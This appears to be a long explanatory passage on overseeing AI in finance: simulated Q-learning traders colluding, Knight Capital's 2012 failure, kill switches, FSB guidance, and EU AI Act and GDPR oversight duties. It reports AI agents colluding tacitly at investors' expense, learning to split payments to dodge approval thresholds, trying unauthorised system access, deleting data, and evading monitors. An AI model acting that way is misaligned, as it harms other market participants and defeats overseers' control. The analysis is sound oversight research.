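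According to the literature review in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that two Q-learning programs setting prices for rival firms learn to collude, charging more than competition would allow. Collusion seemed harder in a financial market, because random trading hides what each participant is doing.

### The simulated market

In each round, the participants trade a new asset that lasts only for that round, much like an option on its last day. *Informed traders* know exactly what the asset will be worth at the end. The main experiments have two informed traders, both Q-learning programs. *Noise traders* buy and sell at random, as people do when they need cash. *Information-insensitive investors*, such as pension funds hedging a risk, ignore news about the asset and buy more when the price is below its usual value. A *market maker* sees the total of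 the informed and random orders, but not who placed them, and sets the price.

An informed trader's reward for the round is

(v − p) × x,

where v is the asset's final value, p is the price and x is the number of units the trader buys (negative if it sells).

Buying pushes the price up, so each trader's order reduces the profit of both. In this example, an asset usually worth 100 will turn out to be worth 112, and each unit the two traders buy raises the price by 1. Without random trading, the model's formulas give the following results.

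| | Each trader buys | Price | Each trader's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competition | 4 | 108 | 16 |
| Cartel | 3 | 106 | 18 |
| One trader breaks the cartel | 4.5 and 3 | 107.5 | 20.25 and 13.5 |

Under competition, neither trader can gain by changing only its own order. They would each earn more if both bought less, but either could then earn even more by buying more while the other kept its order small.

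Dou and colleagues measure collusion by where the programs' profits fall between these two benchmarks:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit).

A score of 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. With little random trading and many information-insensitive investors, the programs averaged about 0.75. Their profits were about 10% higher than under competition, which is most of the 12.5% gain that a perfect cartel of two would make.

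In the example, a score of 0.75 means that each trader buys 3.5 units at a price of 107 and makes a profit of 17.5. The price is then 5 away from the true value, compared with 4 under competition, so the pricing error is 25% larger. These price figures follow from the model's formulas. Dou and colleagues present their own results in graphs, which show that more collusion goes with larger pricing errors, less informative prices, and lower liquidity (the market's capacity to absorb orders).

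### Collusion through punishment

Before each trade, a program receives the last round's price, the last round's value and the current value. For every combination of these, it keeps an estimate of what each of 15 order sizes is worth, for a total of 46,500 estimates. At first it picks orders at random, but it gradually stops doing so.

When random trading is light and there are many information-insensitive investors, training goes through four stages:

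1. Large orders pay well against a rival that is ordering at random, so their estimates rise.
2. As the random choices become rarer, both programs place large orders round after round. Both earn less, and the estimates for large orders fall.
3. Occasional random choices reveal that small orders pay better after a round in which the price moved only moderately. Once both programs place small orders, price moves stay moderate, so the pattern keeps itself going.
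4. After a round in which the price moved a lot, large orders are still the best-rated choice. If one program trades heavily, both do so in the next round, and both lose profit.

The fourth stage works as a punishment, although neither program models a rival or a threat. Each looks up the highest-rated order for the situation. In the example, a trader that breaks the cartel gains 2.25 once, then loses 2 in each round of competition that follows. With the study's discount factor of 0.95, two such rounds cost about 3.7, which is more than the trader gained.

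Dou and colleagues tested this by adding an unexpected random order to the market after training. When the extra order was 0.25% of a program's typical order, the programs didn't react on average. When it was between 2.5% and 15%, both programs traded more aggressively in the next round, by about the same amount whatever the order's size, and somewhat more aggressively in the round after. Economists call this a *price-trigger strategy*, because crossing a price threshold sets off the punishment, no matter who or what moved the price.

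The punishment works only if heavy trading shows up in prices. If there is a lot of random trading, it hides the programs' orders. If there are few information-insensitive investors, the market maker concentrates on inferring the asset's value from the orders it receives. Informed traders must then trade cautiously to avoid revealing what they know, so random orders again dominate the price.

### Collusion through a learning bias

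The programs still earned profits above the competitive level in those noisier conditions, which surprised Dou and colleagues. Here the cause was a fault in how the programs learn, which they call "artificial stupidity".

Random price moves can leave a program with a lasting underestimate of what large orders earn, because a large order gains or loses more than a small one when noise traders happen to move the price. Suppose a large order earns 20.25 on average, but random trading adds or subtracts 300 each time, while the program's estimate for a small order stays at 18. The study's programs give each new result a weight of 0.01, so starting from 20.25, one bad round lowers the large order's estimate by 3, to 17.25. The program then switches to the small order, and with no new results for the large one, the estimate stays too low. One good round would raise the estimate to 23.25, but the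 program would keep placing large orders and further results would correct the error.

Early in training, random choices could correct those errors, but such choices later become too rare. Both programs end up undervaluing large orders, and each profits because the other trades cautiously. Neither program punishes the other for trading more. When Dou and colleagues forced one program to trade more heavily for a round, the other lost money and didn't respond.

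More random trading weakens collusion through punishment but strengthens collusion through the learning bias, so collusion (Δ) is high when there is very little or very much random trading and lower in between. Whether collusion comes from punishment or the learning bias also affects who loses money.

| Information-insensitive investors | Random trading (standard deviation) | Cause of collusion | Profit of each program | Result for information-insensitive investors | Result for noise traders |
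| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Many | 0.1 | Punishment | 54 | −108 | About 0 |
| Many | 100 | Learning bias | 54 | −88 | −20 |
| Many | 250 | Learning bias | 54.5 | +16 | −125 |
| Few | 2 | Learning bias | 0.54 | About 0 | −1.08 |

Most of these losses would occur even without collusion, because informed traders profit at the expense of the others. In the first row, each program would have earned about 49 under competition, so collusion cost the other investors roughly 10 of the 108 they lost.

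### What an overseer could correct

An overseer at one of these firms would see a program making steady profits from orders slightly smaller than they could be, which looks like prudence. Blocking an order wouldn't help, because the problem is that the order is too small. The overseer also has little reason to object, since the firm keeps the profit and people outside it bear the cost.

A penalty in the reward must be tied to a measurable sign of collusion. Δ is unsuitable because calculating it requires the competitive and cartel profits, which the researchers could work out only because they had built the market. Small orders are also a poor sign, because an honest trader with weak information places them too, so f would be close to q in the earlier penalty example. A fine proportional to profit would be easy to apply, but it would leave the ranking of orders unchanged.

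In *Agents of change* (2026), Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, raises the possibility of including public policy goals in what trading agents maximise. One way would be to deduct half the squared pricing error from each trader's reward. In the example, even the members of a perfect cartel would then buy 4.5 units each and bring the price to 109, closer to the true value than ordinary competition does. But each firm's trading profit would fall from 17.5 to 13.5, so no firm would adopt this reward unless a regulator imposed it on everyone. Calculating the deduction also requires knowing the asset's true value soon afterwards, which is possible for an expiring option but not for a share. Dou and colleagues didn't test a penalty of either sort.

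When the researchers removed the last price from the information available to the programs in the low-noise market, Δ dropped to zero. This is the clearest success of any correction in the study, and good evidence that punishment sustained the collusion. Giving the programs more information, such as longer price histories, increased their profits.

Hiding prices is much less promising outside the simulation, because prices are public and trading programs need them for legitimate reasons. In noisy markets, the programs hardly use the last price, so hiding it would not remove the learning bias. Dou and colleagues warn that restricting a program's memory or complexity could make the bias worse.

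Changing how the programs learn addresses the bias more directly. In the March 2025 version of the paper, Dou and colleagues report that collusion through the bias grows when programs give more weight to recent results and so forget older ones faster. A lower weight would reduce this collusion but lengthen training, so the firm would again be paying for a change that reduces its profits.

The remaining option is to supervise the whole market. Existing competition law relies mainly on evidence of communication or shared intent, and these programs have neither. A regulator with access to the programs could use the researchers' method to simulate a small price shock and check whether all the programs begin trading aggressively. This might reveal punishment, but it would miss programs with the learning bias because they don't react to the shock.

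Regulators could also change the conditions that favour collusion. Goldstein, interviewed for Wharton's *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, says these include the concentration of AI technology, monopolies over data and the use of similar algorithms. Simulations by Dou and colleagues support part of this. As the number of informed programs rose from two to nine, collusion weakened in noisy markets, and from four programs upwards it also weakened in quiet ones.

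| Correction | Tested in the simulations? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty for collusion, or reward for accurate prices | No | Unknown |
| Hide the last price | Yes, with little random trading | Collusion disappeared |
| Give less weight to recent results | Yes | Learning bias weakened |
| Increase the number of informed traders | Yes | Collusion weakened |
| Test the programs with price shocks | As research, not as supervision | Revealed punishment but not the learning bias |

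### Risk penalties protect the firm

Designers of trading programs already commonly include a penalty for risk in the reward. A standard version subtracts a multiple of the variance of profit, so that the program avoids strategies that do well on average but could bring large losses.

Dou and colleagues use a term of this form to describe the learning bias. Their programs behave as if the reward were

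profit − (ς/2) × χ² × σᵤ².

Here χ (chi) is how strongly the trader responds to its information, so a trader with a higher χ places larger orders on the same news. σᵤ is the standard deviation of random trading, and ς (a form of sigma) is the weight on risk. The penalty rises with the square of χ because doubling an order doubles the swings in profit and quadruples their variance.

In the study the programs' reward contained no such term, and the bias merely had the same effect. A firm that writes one in deliberately gets the effect from the start. With two traders, and with units chosen so that each unit bought moves the price by 1 and the asset's value has a variance of 1, the competitive response becomes

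χ = 1 / (3 + ςσᵤ²).

Without the penalty, χ is 1/3, which matches the competitive order in the example (4 units for a surprise of 12). When ςσᵤ² equals 1, χ falls to 1/4, which is the cartel's response. Two firms that each added this penalty out of ordinary prudence would trade like a perfect cartel, with no punishment and no error in learning.

Risk penalties can still be useful, since a firm that avoids ruin also spares its lenders and trading partners. But the formula measures only the variability of the firm's own profit, not the accuracy of prices or other investors' losses. An overseer who saw that a program had a strict risk penalty might wrongly conclude that the market was protected as well.

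### Would real trading programs do this?

Some of the criticism concerns the word "collusion". In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while Dou and colleagues deny any agreement, communication or intent. Dou and colleagues define the term by behaviour, saying that traders collude if they earn more than competitive profits and each could gain in the short term by deviating at the others' expense. They concede that the learning bias might not count as collusion under Calvano and colleagues' usage. The label matters a great deal to a court but little to investors, who get the same worse prices either way.

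A more serious objection is that the programs are very simple. Dou and colleagues reply that a minimal program makes collusion through punishment harder to learn, and that richer information increased collusion. Later work uses *deep* reinforcement learning, which replaces the table of estimates with neural networks. *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (2026) links above-competitive results to the agents' memory, and *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) examines collusive behaviour among deep learning agents in similar trading games.

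The reply is weaker for the learning bias. The March 2025 version of the paper accepts that advanced algorithms could disrupt this bias, but argues that no trader would want to introduce one because rivals would follow and everyone's profits would shrink. Yet the first firm to improve its program would profit until the others caught up. The same incentive breaks up ordinary cartels, and in the noisy market a firm faces no punishment for acting on it.

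The market is also simplified. Every informed trader knows the asset's value perfectly, and the asset expires after one round. Dou and colleagues compare this with trading in options and futures close to expiry, and describe the study as a proof of concept with qualitative results. The 10% figure should therefore be read as illustrative. In the main experiments they gave all the programs the same algorithm, which they say helps collusion but isn't necessary for it. *Who Leads and Who Collects* notes that most research on algorithmic collusion shares this limitation and looks at only two firms, although theory and laboratory experiments indicate that collusion is harder with more firms.

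The programs also needed a lot of training, between 20 million and 50 billion rounds, before they settled down. At one round per second during US trading hours, that would take between three and a half years and more than 8,000 years. Dou and colleagues respond that firms train such programs in simulated markets before using them, and their own computers finished an experiment of 1,000 sessions within about six hours. But the programs in the study learned to collude by practising against each other, and a real firm doesn't have its rivals' programs in its simulator. If it practises against copies of its own program, it may end up with one that holds back, but this wouldn't show whether that program would collude with another firm's.

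Little is publicly known about reinforcement learning in live trading. Dou and colleagues report that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses it, that major digital platforms have begun deploying trading bots based on it, and that leading hedge funds are increasingly adopting AI. But the order type is a service Nasdaq offers its customers, so it is weak evidence that speculators use reinforcement learning, and the hedge funds' AI may not be reinforcement learning. Breeden said in June 2026 that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research, though this could change quickly. *Who Leads and Who Collects* reports substantial evidence that pricing algorithms raise prices in practice, but that evidence comes from firms setting prices for goods. None of these sources documents learned collusion in a live financial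 market.

### Simulating a herd

The Bank of England is studying a related danger called *herding*, in which many traders do the same thing at once, for example selling into a falling market and making the fall worse. Traders don't have to profit from herding, and it can happen simply because their programs are alike. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that markets can cope with traders' mistakes when they are independent, but agents trained on similar data, or running the same model, may all make the same mistake.

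Breeden told Parliament's Treasury Committee in an April letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), that the Bank was working with international counterparts on simulations to find out when AI trading agents would herd and amplify a crisis. In her June speech, she named the partners as Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks. The project, called Logos, puts agents based on language models into a simulated market to find out which features of their design lead to herding.

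Neither document gives any results. The simulations may also be weak evidence about the collusion that Dou and colleagues found, because an agent built on a language model starts with behaviour learned in earlier training, while their programs started with only a table of estimates. In November 2026, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned that autonomous trading agents could both collude and amplify volatility, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026).

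Breeden doubts that a person could approve everything such agents do. She suggests that the work on herding could also examine market-wide safeguards, including kill switches that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse. Kill switches could interrupt herding, which moves prices suddenly and visibly, but the kind of collusion in the simulations would never trigger them because the orders are small and prices are steady.

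## Stopping trading algorithms: Knight Capital and the rules since

A kill switch limits damage only if someone uses it in time. On 1 August 2012, staff at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, took about 45 minutes to stop a program that was sending unwanted orders. Knight lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes the failure in its 2013 order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

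The program was a router called SMARS, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It followed rules that programmers had written, had no reward function and did not learn. The case is still relevant because it shows how much harm a fast system can do before people decide to stop it, even when they can see that something is wrong.

### One server out of eight

In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. Power Peg sent out small orders until a counter showed that the customer's whole order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg. If anything had switched it on after that, it would have kept sending orders indefinitely.

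In July 2012 Knight installed new code so its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting on each order) that had once switched on Power Peg. This was safe only if the new code replaced the old on all eight SMARS servers, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

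From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The emails began about 89 minutes before the market opened at 9:30, and the failure then lasted about 45 minutes.

Seven servers then handled their orders correctly. The eighth received 212 customer orders and kept sending small orders for each one, regardless of how many trades had already gone through. SMARS made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 19,000 for every customer order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it would have to buy back.

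In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%. As a result of Knight's trades, some other investors got worse prices than they would have otherwise, and some got better ones.

### Where the 45 minutes went

Dividing the loss by the time gives

$460 million / 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million a minute,

or about $170,000 a second. This is only an average, because Knight's final loss depended on what happened to the positions it was left with.

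When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that mixed positions from several sources, including trades the system couldn't match to a customer's order. Because of this mix, they couldn't quickly tell where the position was coming from. The monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so anyone looking at it had to know them already. It also fell behind when trading was heavy.

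Technology staff looked for the fault while SMARS stayed connected to the market. To try to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still had Power Peg, so orders arriving there now triggered it too. If orders were spread evenly across the servers, the share that went wrong rose from one in eight to all of them.

They presumably suspected the newest code, which is a sensible first guess in most software failures. Looking for the cause before stopping the orders was the more expensive mistake. Knight had given its staff no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, and SMARS handled at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, so a technician would have had good reason to hesitate.

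The harm from a fault like this is roughly

harm = rate of loss × (time to notice + time to decide + time to act).

Once the market had opened, Knight's staff noticed the problem quickly, and most of the 45 minutes came afterwards. A louder alarm at 9:30 would therefore have saved little without a rule about what to do next. Even a well-prepared person who took one minute to decide would have cost the firm about $10 million at the average rate of loss. The people overseeing the Atari games avoided this problem by slowing the game down.

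### Limits that act without a person

The SEC already had a rule against this kind of failure. It adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and most brokers had to comply from July 2011. The rule covers any broker with direct access to an exchange, and requires controls "reasonably designed" to prevent two kinds of order from getting through:

- orders that would take a customer or the whole firm over a credit or capital limit set in advance
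- orders that are probably mistakes, because their price or size is outside set limits, either individually or over a short period, or because they look like duplicates

These are *pre-trade* controls. A computer checks each order against limits that a person has already set, before the order leaves the firm.

Knight had some of these controls, but they were in the wrong places.

| Control | What stops the orders | At Knight |
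| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit on the price of each order | A machine, before the trade | Present, but didn't apply to the 212 orders |
| Comparison of orders leaving the router with those entering it | A machine, before the trade | Missing |
| Capital limit for the whole firm | A machine, before the trade | Not connected to the router |
| Screen showing the firm's positions | A person, after the trade | Present, without alerts |
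| Disconnecting the router | A person, after the trade | No procedure |

The price limit would have helped little even if it had applied. It blocked orders priced more than 9.5% away from the market, so it would have let through an unwanted order at a normal price. The orders were unreasonable only in total, and only a control that added them up could have caught the problem.

Knight had set a suitable limit of $2 million on the account where the trades piled up, but nothing stopped the router when the account exceeded it. The unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion, growing by about $2.5 million a second on average. At that rate, they would have passed the limit within the first second. Even if they had grown a hundred times more slowly at first, an automatic stop at the limit would have come within a minute and a half. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its positions; the same percentage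 loss on $2 million would have been $140,000.

The firm knew how to build such a stop, because one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. But this account had other uses, so a strict limit on it might also have interrupted normal business.

### The European kill function

EU law specifies more of the required controls. Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a *kill function*, the ability to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately on every exchange they use. Before firms use an algorithm or substantially change it, they must also test it in an environment separate from the live market. They must then begin live trading under preset limits.

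The regulation also requires automatic controls on price, order size and the number of messages a firm sends. Monitoring systems must raise alerts within five seconds. At Knight's average rate of loss, a firm would lose about $850,000 in those five seconds, and about $10 million more for each minute its staff then spent deciding what to do.

A kill function that cancels orders doesn't undo completed trades, and a router that is still running can send new orders. Testing the new code wouldn't have prevented Knight's losses, because the new code worked. The fault was on the server that never received it, so Knight needed to check what was installed on each server.

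A throttle on repeated trades is the European control that best fits the Knight failure. After a set number of repetitions, the trading system must switch off automatically and stay off until a designated employee switches it back on. The employee only has to decide when to restart trading, which is less urgent than stopping it. If the employee is slow or absent, the firm loses some business, whereas at Knight every minute of delay in stopping the system added to the harm.

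### Why regulators doubt that people can approve everything

Financial firms are considering AI agents that carry out a series of actions by themselves, such as paying bills, moving money or trading. In 2026, firms and regulators said that having a person approve each action often wouldn't work.

The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (February 2026) covers three meetings with banks and insurers in late 2025. Participants said that AI agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop, and that the usual way of approving a model, by understanding how its inputs lead to its outputs, was becoming untenable for complex systems. Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on the outcomes a system as a whole can produce. These firms would have to pay for the approvals, and most of them saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI.

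The Bank's position changed during the year. In an April letter to Parliament, Breeden described an approach based on keeping existing regulation flexible, and said the Bank would act when justified. In June she told a European Central Bank conference that relying on a human in the loop for every action by an agent was "unlikely to be realistic". She said existing frameworks were not built for autonomous agents and that more sophisticated ones might be necessary. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, described the speech as a potential shift after years of the Bank insisting that existing frameworks were sufficient.

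In May, executives from the Bank and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned that having people check individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, a report on Risk.net. They wanted firms to assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process in which the AI is used, as firms already do for processes without AI.

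These statements concern different problems. A person with plenty of time to review an AI-written credit report can still miss an error, while a person watching a trading agent may recognise an error too late to correct it. A loan application can wait for review, but an order in a moving market may be worthless by the time anyone approves it. EU law also has separate requirements for credit scoring.

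### What they propose instead

The Financial Stability Board's proposals went through two versions in 2026. The June draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), recommended clear responsibilities throughout a firm, continuous monitoring, and human oversight in proportion to the risk. It also warned that agents might stray from a firm's intentions before staff noticed or could intervene, Reuters reported. For agents that handle money, the draft suggested that one or two people approve any transaction above a set value, and that firms restrict the agents' access to payment systems and record every transaction, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*.

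The final guidance of 15 October emphasises human oversight more than the draft did. Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that the guidance calls for more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses and for clear, risk-based triggers that make an agent seek approval. The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees" and warned instead that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. Regulators have therefore kept human approval but want to reserve it for the most important decisions.

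Suppose a firm's agents make 100,000 payments a day and a person needs one minute to check each. Checking them all would take about 1,670 hours a day. If only the largest 0.5% needed approval, checking would take about eight hours a day, which one person could do.

The threshold also creates a new proxy. If payments above $10,000 need approval, an agent can send $50,000 without approval by splitting it into six smaller payments. An agent trained by reward could learn to do this because payments that need approval take longer, much as the agent in the spacecraft simulation learned to stay in the air and avoid the emergency stop. The market access rule addresses the equivalent problem in trading by covering orders placed over a short period as well as individual orders. A payment threshold likewise needs to cover the total paid over a short period.

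An agent may also bypass the limits. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case from the final FSB report. A large life insurer tested its AI agents and found that people could manipulate them into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. A limit is useful only if the agent can't change the part of the system that contains it.

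Continuous monitoring is the other main proposal, and some of it will be automatic because people can't read everything agents do. The Asian Banker reports that some securities regulators are experimenting with AI systems that assess other AI systems. These could keep up with an agent, but they need their own checks because an agent can learn to get past them, as one did with the Blocker in Road Runner.

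### When stopping is also dangerous

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority run the AI Consortium, a group of outside experts who do not speak for the regulators. In February, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members discussed how fast-acting AI agents could leave firms too little time to use kill switches or to alert senior staff to a problem. Some also worried that a firm using a kill switch to stop a faulty system could block payments across the financial system.

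Knight's staff had to choose, without a plan, between disconnecting an important router and continuing to lose money. This is a good reason to prepare smaller stops in advance, such as one for each agent, market or type of transaction.

The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) list four steps that members proposed in June for handling failures of unfamiliar AI systems: identify the type of failure, detect it from observable signals, determine the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and apply predefined controls to contain it. Because containment comes last, a firm that followed the steps strictly in order could repeat Knight's mistake of diagnosing the fault while orders were still going out. With a fast system, containing the failure first would be safer, provided that stopping the system does little harm.

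Some members had asked in February whether AI brings new dangers compared with older trading algorithms. Others answered that AI systems can respond differently to the same input and operate on a larger scale. The first difference makes tests less reliable. Knight could have found the fault in Power Peg by running it once, but an AI agent might pass a test and then act differently in the same situation.

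### Responsibility without the power to stop

*The Agentic Shift*, Trusted Agents' newsletter on AI agents, points out that named people remain accountable while the time between a warning and its consequences shrinks. Making someone responsible for an AI system doesn't give that person more time to stop it. Unless the firm also builds in a way to intervene, naming someone only establishes whom to blame after the harm is done.

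The market access rule requires a broker's chief executive to certify every year that the firm's controls comply. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, five months before the failure. Because of a drafting error that he didn't notice, it stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply. Eight senior employees had signed similar statements for him, and all of them believed that Knight was following the rule. The reviews behind these statements hadn't considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

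A responsible executive can do most of the useful work before anything goes wrong. Nobody could have matched the router's speed on 1 August, but in the preceding months the chief executive could have ordered a second check of new installations, an automatic firm-wide limit and a rule for disconnecting faulty systems. The SEC concluded that a simple written double-check could have prevented the whole event. Someone who approves individual outputs has no authority over these safeguards, which is one reason to make a single person answerable for the whole process.

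But responsibility works this way only if the person responsible learns what is missing. Knight had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system without checking whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

Fear of a fine is unlikely to make firms install limits. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the agency's first enforcement action under the rule. Knight's trading losses had averaged that much every 70 seconds. The risk of losing hundreds of millions should have been a far stronger incentive to install a limit, but it hadn't been enough.

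Specific duties that an inspector can check, such as connecting the capital limit to the router, look more promising than a general duty to be responsible. The FSB's 12 practices are voluntary, although firms must still obey national law. A firm could therefore adopt the practice on accountability and name an executive, but give that executive no automatic limits or tested way to shut the agent down.

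## What European and American rules require of human oversight

The Financial Stability Board's practices are voluntary, but the EU's AI Act will make some of the same ideas compulsory. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and many of its duties concern *high-risk systems*, which have a use listed in the Act or are part of certain regulated products. It divides those duties between the *provider*, usually the company that develops the system, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. A company that sells a program for scoring loan applicants is a provider, and a bank that uses the program is a deployer.

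### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five abilities the overseer must have. The right-hand column shows what each might mean for a program that recommends drug doses.

| Ability | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults | Know that some fluid losses never reach the electronic record |
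| Remain aware of automation bias | Notice the temptation to accept a dose because the program suggested it |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether a dose is meant for one hour or four |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Give a different dose |
| Interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | Stop an automatic pump without suddenly cutting off a drug the patient depends on |

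The provider must deliver a system that gives overseers these abilities, "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 14 does not specify a minimum share of errors that they must catch or how quickly they must be able to stop the system. A dosing program could therefore satisfy all five points while doctors still let some dangerous doses through.

The Act's wording on automation bias is especially weak. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note that providers have to enable awareness of this bias. But people can know about it and still give in to it, like the physicians who followed faulty advice after a 20-hour course on AI. If an on-screen warning satisfies the law, this part of Article 14 will probably change little.

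The Act has a stricter rule for one use, identifying people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Article 14 doesn't require two people to confirm decisions about drug doses or loans.

### What the hospital or bank must do

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Without authority or support, even an expert can be ineffective as an overseer. For example, a clerk who needs a manager's permission to overturn a credit score arguably lacks authority, and a doctor with no time to read the chart lacks support.

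The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists further duties for deployers. They must monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules already set by financial law. Deployers must also tell people when one of the listed high-risk systems helps to make a decision about them.

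Deployers can organise the work as they like, so Article 26 does not limit how many files a clerk has to check in a day. McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says who the overseer is or exactly how to do the job. She also argues that AI systems penalise the person who overrides them. In her example, a model can treat a user's corrections as abnormal, forcing the user to start over.

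### Which systems the rules cover, and from when

A medical AI system usually becomes high-risk through product law. It qualifies if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess the device. A dosing program like the AI Clinician would probably qualify. Financial systems become high-risk only if their use is on a list, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* reproduces. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives examples of uses that are and are not high-risk.

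| Use | High-risk? | Oversight duties start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI in medical devices that need outside assessment | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
| Scoring a person's creditworthiness | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Assessing risk and setting prices for a person's life or health insurance | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Detecting financial fraud | No | – |
| Checking health insurance claims | No | – |
| Lending to clients against their securities (margin credit) | No | – |
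| Trading algorithms | Not listed | – |

The financial part of the list is about individuals' access to services they need, so it leaves out systems that harm investors in general. Article 14 wouldn't have covered Knight's router or the trading programs that learned to collude, though separate rules on trading controls apply to algorithmic trading firms.

None of these oversight duties applies yet. The EU's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, attributes the delay to late technical standards and national authorities that weren't ready.

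Systems on the market before the deadline can also avoid some of the duties. The original Act gave them a grace period, and the amendment clarifies its scope. Once a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, unless the design changes significantly. This spares companies from redoing finished work, but it also gives them a reason not to redesign an old system, even if the new design would be easier to oversee.

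The amendment lets the European Commission limit some of the Act's requirements for regulated products, such as medical devices, where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. It can limit Article 14 but not Article 26, so a hospital would still have to appoint competent overseers.

### A clerk who approves nearly every score

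Suppose a bank buys credit scores from an agency, and a clerk must confirm every refusal. In one week, the scores lead to 300 proposed refusals. The clerk has six hours to review them, or 72 seconds per file, and overturns three. A person has signed every decision, but 99% of the proposed refusals stand.

That figure alone doesn't show that the clerk is careless. The clerk may have caught every error if only three of the refusals were wrong, but caught at most a tenth if 30 were. To find out, the bank would have to plant known errors or have someone carefully review a sample of files.

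Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally bars organisations from letting a machine alone make decisions that significantly affect people. The law can treat a bank's decision as automated even if the bank argues that its clerk made it.

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a similar argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21, 2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and wanted some of it deleted. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

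The judges worked through three conditions:

1. There must be a decision. They read the word broadly enough to include calculating a score.
2. It must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's scoring did.
3. It must have legal or similarly significant effects. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases.

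When a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision. The judges wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted, the bank rather than SCHUFA would have to explain how the score was made, but generally only SCHUFA would have that information.

Automated decisions of this kind are prohibited unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must have the right to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

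In the example, the agency's score would probably count as an automated decision despite the clerk's signature. The Court set no percentage, but 99% is hard to distinguish from "almost all cases". This is less certain if the bank calculates the score itself. The SCHUFA ruling concerned a score passed from one company to another, and a bank with its own model can't claim that another company holds the information. A court might still apply the same reasoning and ask what actually determined the outcome.

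The right to contest a decision brings in a human reviewer at a better time, after an applicant has objected. If 15 of the 300 applicants objected, the clerk could spend 24 minutes on each of them in the same six hours and compare the applicant's own account with the score. However, people who don't object get no review.

### Systems that keep learning

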